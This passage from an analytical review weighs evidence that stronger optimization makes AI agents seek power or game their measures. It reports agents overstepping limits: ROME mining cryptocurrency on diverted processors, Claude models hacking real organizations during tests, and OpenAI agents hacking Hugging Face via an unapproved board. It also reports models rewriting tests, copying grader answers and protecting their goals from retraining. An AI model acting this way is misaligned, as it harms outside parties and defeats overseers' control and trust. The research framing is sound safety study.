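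He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that avoiding shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already taking over, but not why it would want to take over. A defender can reply that people who might switch the agent off are an obstacle to almost any goal. The amount of power the agent then needs depends on how hard people try to stop it, which the theorem doesn't address.

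In his second objection, he supposes that designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep in a thousand different ways but can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most reward functions would now favour going to Dreamland, so the designers would have an easy way to retire their agents. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see the thousand states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would choose. The objection is strong, because anyone who uses the count has to know which differences between states the agent cares about, and that requires knowing something about its target.

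The third objection is that shuffling an agent's goals tells us little about that particular agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime. Whether the same is true of trained agents depends on their training.

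Thorstad's argument is weaker when he cites a conversation with GPT-4o as evidence that language models understand goals too well to take them literally. He asked the model to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can answer an easy question correctly, but it is only weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to a laboratory.

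If Thorstad is right, agents may often use convenient means, but we should expect them to stop when those means would seriously hurt others, even if going further would help them achieve their goals. Researchers can look for that stopping point by varying how much harm a shortcut does while keeping it equally useful.

### Stated plans across one model's training

The most direct test of whether training increases power-seeking uses InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios. He et al. (2025) built it to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second model judges whether each response shows the behaviour in question.

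To isolate the effect of training, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same scenarios and scoring to test one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training (checkpoints). Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then to prefer better answers to worse ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

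| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
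| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the rise that Alparslan and colleagues place early in reinforcement learning happened during DPO, before reinforcement learning began. From the end of DPO to step 450, the rate of instrumental responses stayed between 34% and 41%, except for a peak at step 200 whose intervals overlap heavily with those of its neighbours. The data fit a flat start followed by a long decline about as well as they fit the rise and fall that the paper describes. Either way, there were far fewer instrumental responses at the end of reinforcement learning than at the start.

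The evidence for the final drop is fairly good, though the paper reports its significance inconsistently. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, which assumes less about the distribution of the data. The body gives 0.009 and 0.02 and shows that the tests were one-sided, checking only for a decrease. Doubling the body's figures to allow for change in either direction gives 0.018 and 0.04. If the abstract's figures are also one-sided, doubling them gives 0.03 and 0.06, and the Wilcoxon result would narrowly miss the usual cut-off of 0.05.

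A simpler check counts only the scenarios whose classification changed between SFT and the final model. Of these, 13 went from instrumental to not instrumental, and 3 went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

The height of the peak is much less certain. Alparslan and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same responses. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of them on average and on 88.2% at the final checkpoint, but on only 55.3% at step 200, where the rate was highest. That is barely above chance, since GPT-4o labeled 46% of the step-200 responses instrumental and a second judge that answered at random would have agreed with it between 46% and 54% of the time.

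Threatening language in the scenarios doesn't seem to explain the decline. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each scenario for harmful wording, a socially good purpose and presenting humans as obstacles. Together these features accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. Removing a pattern in the scores associated with harmful wording didn't change the difference between the SFT and final models.

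In a larger model from the same family, OLMo-3-32B-Think, the rate of instrumental responses fell from 35.5% after SFT (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% in the final model (13.2–32.9%). This agrees with the smaller model's results, but the larger model gave more instrumental responses at both stages. In the final models, 13 scenarios drew instrumental responses only from the larger one and 5 only from the smaller. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence of a difference. The trend version of the claim looks worse if we measure optimization strength by training steps, and slightly better if we measure it by model size.

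Results from another model family don't settle the matter. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran InstrumentalEval on Qwen3 models of two sizes, adding a short instruction to each scenario that either encouraged or forbade instrumental behaviour. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the larger model showed instrumental behaviour at a rate of 81.7% with encouragement and 2.8% with the prohibition, compared with 71.8% and 4.2% for the smaller model. The difference between the two sizes under the prohibition is about one scenario. Among the versions trained to reason at length, the larger model had the lower rate under both instructions. The wording of the instruction affected the rate far more than model size did, though part of the drop under the prohibition came from models declining the task.

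All these figures measure what models write. One scenario asks a model organizing a climate conference how it would deal with influential sceptics, and invites it to include steps that people might not immediately notice. An underhand proposal could reveal a tendency in the model, or it could simply answer the question. The OLMo rate may also have fallen because training made the model less inclined to plan this way, or only less inclined to write such plans down. Alparslan and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), so if later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, the limit may have cut off more of their responses before they reached a plan.

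### What agents do when the honest route fails

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, scored actions instead. They put agents built on ten models into small simulated workplaces with files, policies and tools. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, a cloud service's budget was running out, and the agent had to keep the service from slowing down. It could scale the service back and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or using an account with more access. A program checked the state of the system afterwards, so the score didn't depend on the agent's explanation.

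Agents used a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for two thirds of the cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did in 168 runs each, so the 95% upper limit on each model's rate is about 1.8%. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases.

The researchers changed one condition at a time to find what drove the behaviour. With the official route open and the shortcut forbidden, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, the number rose to 37. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. In the most informative comparison for A2, the researchers allowed the shortcut but varied whether it helped. Agents took a useful shortcut in 17 of 210 runs and a useless one in 1. So agents used extra access when it served the task, as instrumental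 convergence predicts, rather than for its own sake or because somebody had mentioned it.

The study supports only part of the premise, though. Instrumental convergence is about means that are useful for many different final goals, and each shortcut in the study served the agent's existing task. Most agents also tried the official procedure first. Facing the same blocked budget request, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and expected the finance department to sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Thorstad would expect some agents to behave like GPT-5.5, whose behaviour also shows that an agent that can use a shortcut may not use it.

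In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was stuck. These results are encouraging for restraining present agents, but they are weaker evidence about A4, because these agents had no strong reason to get round the reminder.

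### Computing power that nobody asked for

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on ROME, a language model trained for software work, gives the clearest report of an agent taking resources outside a test designed to tempt it. The paper reports that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the developers' training servers. The developers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that an agent undergoing reinforcement learning had started the activity itself. It had probed internal networks, opened a remote connection to an outside address, and diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. The agent had not been asked to do any of this and did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

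The developers call these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but "instrumental" is harder to justify than "side effects". Mining would be instrumental if the money or the processors helped the agent complete its programming tasks, and the developers don't describe any way they did. Mining also took computing power away from the training run. The agent may have been pursuing resources for later use, imitating something in its training data, or stumbling into behaviour that the reward did nothing to discourage.

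Even so, the case is more troubling than a shortcut in a simulated office, because the agent crossed a real boundary and its developers learned of it from firewall alerts. It also fits the first half of Omohundro's prediction, that systems would try to acquire resources unless somebody counteracts the tendency. But it is poor evidence for a trend, because *Let It Flow* gives no rate for the behaviour and the alerts were intermittent across several runs, with no clear pattern over time. Showing a trend would require the number of attempts at successive stages of training.

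### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, agents from leading developers broke into outside systems during testing. According to TechSpot, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had compromised three organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access to the internet.

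Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, by which time the number of incidents had risen to four. All of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

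Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure would understate the tendency if most of the runs had no route to the internet, since an agent in a sealed test can't break into anything outside it. A more useful figure would be how often the agent went beyond its permitted targets among the runs with a live connection.

The incident at OpenAI involved more coordination. In July, OpenAI agents organized a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days examining what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. The report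 is therefore a better source than a company's account alone, although the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices.

These events have at least three possible explanations. The agents may have broken in because access and a way to communicate are useful for many goals. They may have pursued their assigned goal without regard for limits. Or they may have behaved reasonably for what they took to be a game, and the testers were at fault for connecting it to the real world.

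A misconfigured connection clearly contributed to the four Anthropic incidents, but it can't fully explain them. A model should stop if it notices that its practice target belongs to a real company, and Anthropic's own assessment is that the models had evidence of this and discounted it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

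Recklessness fits the Anthropic cases best. It also fits a June progress report by METR (2026), which found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power. The report came out before the Hugging Face hack, and the agents' message board is a reason to check whether that is still true. Agents that wanted lasting power would presumably try to keep the message board, or the access it helped them gain, after achieving their immediate goal.

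A merely reckless agent can still be dangerous in the way Bostrom and Omohundro describe, since that danger comes from indifference and doesn't require a wish to dominate. But the capture-the-flag incidents are weak evidence on whether the target matters, because the testers had asked the models to break into computers, and the models broke into the wrong ones. If the danger doesn't depend on the target, agents with unrelated jobs, such as cutting a school's heating bill, should carry out similar intrusions. ROME is more relevant because its agent had programming tasks that didn't require any intrusion, but the link between the agent's behaviour and its target is missing.

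### Protecting a goal from training

Writers on instrumental convergence also expect agents to protect their goals. An agent whose goal is high test scores will expect lower scores if somebody retrains it to care about attendance, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a kind goal.

In October 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a possible example in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

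Because the model meant well, this is better evidence for target-independence than an example involving a malicious model would be. If only models with bad goals tried to protect them, developers could solve the problem by choosing good goals. But protecting a goal helps achieve almost any target, and a model that protects what it takes to be its developers' wishes would be harder to correct if it had misunderstood them. The evidence is limited to occasional reasoning in one model. To connect it with optimization strength, researchers would have to measure how often earlier and later checkpoints reason this way and test whether the reasoning changes what they do.

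### What a flat or falling trend would show

The OLMo results are the closest thing to a measured trend, and they show a fall for most of the reinforcement-learning stage, which counts against the trend version. Suppose someone who believes that version would have given a fall like this a 20% chance, and someone who rejects it would have given it 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so a person who started at even odds should lower their credence in the trend version to about 29%. The moderate agreement between the judges and the use of written answers are reasons to update less than that. The results barely count against the limit version, because nobody thinks a model with seven billion parameters is near the limit.

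The cause of a decline in power-seeking also matters. After the firewall alerts, ROME's developers wrote scenarios with hidden security hazards and trained the model on examples of safe behaviour. If the intrusions then stopped, that would show that developers can suppress the behaviour at that strength of optimization. This would be good news about the systems people actually build, but it wouldn't contradict Omohundro, who made an exception for drives that are explicitly counteracted. OLMo's case counts more against the theory. The rewards that Alparslan and colleagues describe depend on whether an answer is right, with no penalty for planning to avoid shutdown. They suggest that such narrow rewards give a model little reason to seek power. If so, strong optimization for a narrow target can leave power-seeking flat or reduce it, and the thesis would need more exceptions than its defenders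 usually allow.

Danger can also rise when models try to get past restrictions less often. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far, but also better than earlier models at working around restrictions. Suppose an older model tries to get past a restriction in 10% of runs and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, while a newer one tries in 5% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. Attempts halve, but successes rise from 1 to 5 per 1,000 runs.

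Finally, a flat trend is weak evidence if the agents had nothing to gain from the behavior being measured. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' comparison of useful and useless shortcuts could address this problem. Researchers could run it on successive checkpoints of one model, with several unrelated targets, and record the difference between the rates at which the model takes each kind of shortcut. If the difference grew from 2 percentage points to 20 across most of the targets, the trend version would have passed a serious test. If it stayed at 2 or shrank, and the agents had shown they could find and use the shortcut when told to, A2 would lose support.

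## What happens when a fixed flawed measure is optimized harder

Researchers can also test the thesis by keeping one flawed proxy unchanged and optimizing it harder and harder. Most evidence of this kind comes from reward models, which are networks that predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons, then use its scores as the target when they train a chatbot or choose among its answers.

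### A gold standard and its imitations

Measuring how quality changes as optimization gets stronger takes a great many human judgements. To avoid the expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth, used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

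They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. To measure strength, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the optimized chatbot's answers with those of the original. If the original gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the optimized version gives it with probability P(x), then

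KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all answers.

Suppose the original chatbot gives each of two answers half the time, and the optimized one gives the first answer 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling, the formula reduces to log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is 5.9 nats when choosing the best of 1,000 answers and only 10 when choosing the best of 60,000.

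Gao and colleagues defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the original chatbot's average answer. The constants α and β depend on the proxy; α governs the early gains and β the later losses. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, returns to zero at d = 10 and is negative after that. With these invented constants, few people would see the decline, because d = 5 means 25 nats. Reaching that would take about 200 billion answers per question.

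Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Ngo asked Yudkowsky for this kind of advance prediction, although this one concerns the quality of chatbot answers, not danger.

Two other findings complicate the idea that strength is what matters. Larger proxies had steadily smaller values of β, so the same amount of optimization did less damage when the proxy was better. A larger chatbot also didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The chatbot with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

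KL divergence is a good measure of optimization strength only when comparing runs of the same method. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and a chatbot can move far from its starting point in ways unrelated to the reward.

Luck in the scores (regressional Goodhart) can't explain the decline in the gold score by itself. In the simple model that Gao and colleagues analyse, it slows the score's rise but never reverses it. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length long after it stops helping. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

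### What later work has done to the curves

The rise and fall has held up better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n.

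*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward from best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n grows. It may therefore rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

The newest revision accounts for how much data the proxy was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. More optimization helps until K reaches about log M, and after that only more data can help. Adding data helps slowly, because doubling the gain means quadrupling log M. A developer with 10,000 comparisons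 would need 10,000 to the fourth power, or 10 quadrillion. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because log M fitted the results for their smallest proxy almost as well as √log M did.

Their proof also helps explain when over-optimization does damage. It uses a proxy that gives each answer its expected gold score, given the comparisons so far. The average gold score of the chosen answers then equals their average proxy score, so optimizing harder may stop helping but can't make the answers worse on average. A decline therefore requires a proxy that overrates the answers optimization selects.

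### Useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it. They use this model to work out when extra optimization is useless (weak Goodhart) and when it is harmful (strong Goodhart). Optimizing means keeping only options that score above a threshold m on M, and optimizing harder means raising m.

Suppose half of the school agent's lesson plans would raise pupils' knowledge by 1 point and the other half would do nothing. The agent's estimate of each plan's benefit includes a random error. A useful plan clears the bar m if its error is above m − 1, and a useless plan clears it if its error is above m. The table gives the share of useful plans among those that clear the bar, for three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors exceed x with probability e^−x, and the power-law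 errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

| Bar | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Large normal errors are so rare that a plan with a very high score is almost certainly useful, and raising the required score keeps helping. With exponential errors, an error above m is always about 2.7 times rarer than one above m − 1, so raising the required score makes no difference, which is weak Goodhart. The power law has a heavy tail, so the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. An error above 100 is only 3% less likely than one above 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about the plan's usefulness. Raising the required score from 2 to 100 loses nearly all the benefit of selection,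 which is strong Goodhart.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for goals that can take any value between 0 and 1. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. However, if excellent options are common enough compared with large errors, the measure stays reliable however hard it is optimized. If they aren't, the damage may still appear only under very strict selection. In one of their examples, strong Goodhart appears only when the selection is down to about the top one in four million, so a laboratory that chose the best of 1,000 options would have seen nothing wrong.

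"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. In the table, the share of useful plans falls back towards the original 50% but never below it, so even the strictest selection does no worse than picking plans at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, use "strong" only for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law column is weak Goodhart by their definitions.

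### When the worst options have the largest errors

Results can fall far below the starting point if the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which optimizing the measure makes the goal worse without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens because the errors have the heaviest tails for the worst options.

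In the school example, suppose one lesson plan in a thousand is ruinous, with a true value of −10, and the rest are split evenly between useful and useless. The measure's errors are normally distributed for ordinary plans but follow a power law for ruinous ones. If the bar for passing is a score of 4, fewer than one in a thousand of the plans that pass are ruinous. The share rises to about 2% with a bar of 5, 63% with a bar of 6, and over 99% with a bar of 7. Up to a bar of 4, stricter selection looks like a clear success. A threshold can therefore arise without any change in the target or the way the agent searches.

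When errors depend on the goal, the outcome depends on more than the shape of the error tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal, and a *lighter* error tail makes the goal's value fall faster. The outcome also depends on which options the errors favour. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can lead to reward hacking if the proxy scores a bad output above the best one, while a bad output with a middling score may only slow training.

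Feedback between a system and its users is one way such errors might arise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already watched. The designers' measure underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Of 100,000 possible settings, the one the measure ranked highest had a true score of 986, while the best had 56,539. The simulation shows that a fairly good correlation does little to prevent this kind of failure, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as compelling evidence about real recommender systems.

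### Whether a penalty for drifting helps

Developers often try to prevent over-optimization by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the chatbot drifted but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose a chatbot's proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, and training makes its answers score above 1,000 in 1% of cases. Its average reward rises by about 15, with a penalty of only 0.15 nats. If its answers instead score above a million in one case in 100,000, the average still rises by about 15, but the penalty falls to 0.0003 nats. By making its high-scoring answers rarer and more extreme,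 the chatbot can get the same reward with almost no penalty. With an exponential tail, the first change would raise the average by about 10, with a penalty of about 10 nats.

Meanwhile, the answers may be no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", and the catastrophe is a wasted training run. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises quality without limit.

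Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. That makes the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues think the decline most likely happened because errors depend on quality, but they say the OpenAI reward models in those experiments may instead have had heavier tails.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made the tail of the proxy rewards heavier. They raised the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing the ranking of any two answers. The gold score, which comes from a second, stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. It typically rose and levelled off under a Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalizes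 making particular answers much more likely.

This is useful evidence because the exaggeration didn't change the ranking of answers. Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so it would have picked the same answers from any given batch either way. The damage a flawed proxy does can therefore depend on the optimization method and the form of the penalty, as well as on how strongly the proxy is optimized. However, the heavy tails were artificial, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models have them.

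### A theorem about virtually any fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), provides the strongest theoretical support for the thesis. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing virtually any such objective causes a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what its designers want.

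They count a result as a catastrophe only if it is worse than what the designers would get from an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designers' wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. They expect a highly capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal to produce a far worse result than that, and they set the threshold for catastrophe somewhere between the two. A lost reward alone therefore does not qualify.

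The theorem gives a minimum for the information the objective must contain. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs on its list. The list must be long because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. If picking out one safe outcome takes 4 bits and any given outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the objective needs at least four billion bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, and Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons.

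The size of the requirement depends on how far knowledge about one outcome carries over to others. The basic theorem assumes that it doesn't carry over at all. An extension allows perfect generalization within clusters of similar outcomes but none between them, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would probably still be prohibitive. They concede that real values are unlikely to fit either assumption exactly. Someone who learns that people object to arsenic in the water supply can guess how they would feel about cyanide, and may also learn something about how they would feel about a burst dam. If systems can generalize that broadly, the requirement could be far lower. Grace's remark about image generators that learn to draw noses is a reason to think they might.

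Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some objective with very little information improves on the starting point if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Their result thus supports a conditional version of the thesis, about the limit of increasing capability. It doesn't establish how capable an agent must be before the danger begins.

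### What the tail of the error would settle

A flawed measure isn't enough to make strong optimization harmful. The proxy with normal errors gives almost every lesson plan the wrong score, yet optimizing it harder keeps leading to better choices. This counts against the claim that strong optimization is dangerous whatever its target, insofar as its defenders rely on Goodhart's law. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that optimizing a flawed measure hard enough does harm when very large errors are common enough or when they favour the worst options. Defenders can still appeal to instrumental convergence, which this evidence doesn't test. A chatbot that only writes answers for scoring has no resources to seize, and the models of Goodhart's law don't include any.

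Researchers would need to measure the tail of the proxy's error to find out which case a real system falls into. They could sample outputs from the system before optimization, have people grade them without seeing the proxy's scores, and record the difference between the two scores. If errors followed the power law from the lesson-plan example, about 10 out of 10,000 would exceed 10. Researchers would have only about a 36% chance of finding even one that large if errors followed the exponential. They should also record which kinds of output tend to have large errors. This is harder because a sample of 10,000 lesson plans would contain only about ten ruinous ones, too few to show the shape of their tail.

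The tail of the proxy's scores is much easier to measure than the tail of its errors, but the two can differ. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail of the scores separately for each question put to a chatbot and selects answers more cautiously when it is heavy. This improved results on several benchmarks. A heavy tail in the scores doesn't show that the errors are heavy-tailed, because the few very high scores may belong to excellent answers. A light tail is more informative, because heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too.

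Even a steep fall in true reward needn't endanger anyone. When the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments returns to zero, the chatbot's answers are as good as they were before optimization. If the score falls below zero, the answers are worse, perhaps because they ramble. Both sides of the argument expected reward models to fail this way, so the finding should hardly change anyone's view of whether strong optimizers threaten human survival.

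The lost reward becomes a danger if the system controls something people depend on. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The measured score improves until the blackout. To detect this kind of danger, researchers would have to give agents control of a simulated grid and count the blackouts as they optimized the agents harder.

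## Whether stronger models cheat more

Optimization also gets stronger when developers build more capable agents or train them for longer. Such an agent can look for its own ways to beat a test, which a chatbot trained against a reward model rarely gets the chance to do. If the trend version of the thesis is true, stronger agents should cheat more often or do more harm when they cheat. Some benchmark results support this prediction and others contradict it, in large part because the studies count cheating differently.

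A cheating rate depends on both capability (whether an agent can find and carry out a shortcut) and inclination (whether it takes a shortcut it has found). Neither a pupil who can't find the answer key nor one who finds it and leaves it alone will cheat, but the first might start if they were cleverer.

### Where cheating rises with training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long office-style tasks, such as searching server logs, training a small predictive model or making a program run faster. Each task has an honest solution, and a program checks the record of the model's actions for exploits. In one task, the model had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a folder of the grader's files and copied them in two steps.

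The most informative comparison is between two models that DeepSeek built on the same base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%), with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. R1-Zero was only slightly better at the tasks, completing 81.2% against V3's 77.8%. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in everything DeepSeek did after building the base model. V3 might cheat less because of something it learned from the example answers.

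Pairs of models from three other developers show the same pattern. The rate is 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second model in each pair is the one whose training Thaman judged to rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than Sonnet 4.5 and completed slightly fewer tasks, so that pair counts against the idea that newer or more capable models cheat more. It supports a claim about the kind of training, though that support depends on Thaman's judgment, since Sonnet 4.5's training also included reinforcement learning.

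*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that controls the training directly. Small open models had to solve a puzzle by combining several numbers to reach a target. The model received one file for its solution and another that tested it, and could edit both. It could solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that it always passed. Training rewarded the model for passing the test (plus a little for correct formatting), while the researchers separately checked whether it had solved the original puzzle.

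The researchers first trained eight models this way. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then added a step before reinforcement learning, in which the models learned from about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, happened to involve cheating. Several models that had not learned to cheat before began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles, while Llama3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat.

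When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Fewer than 200 examples therefore determined whether the same amount of optimization for the same reward produced a model that hardly cheated or one that almost always did.

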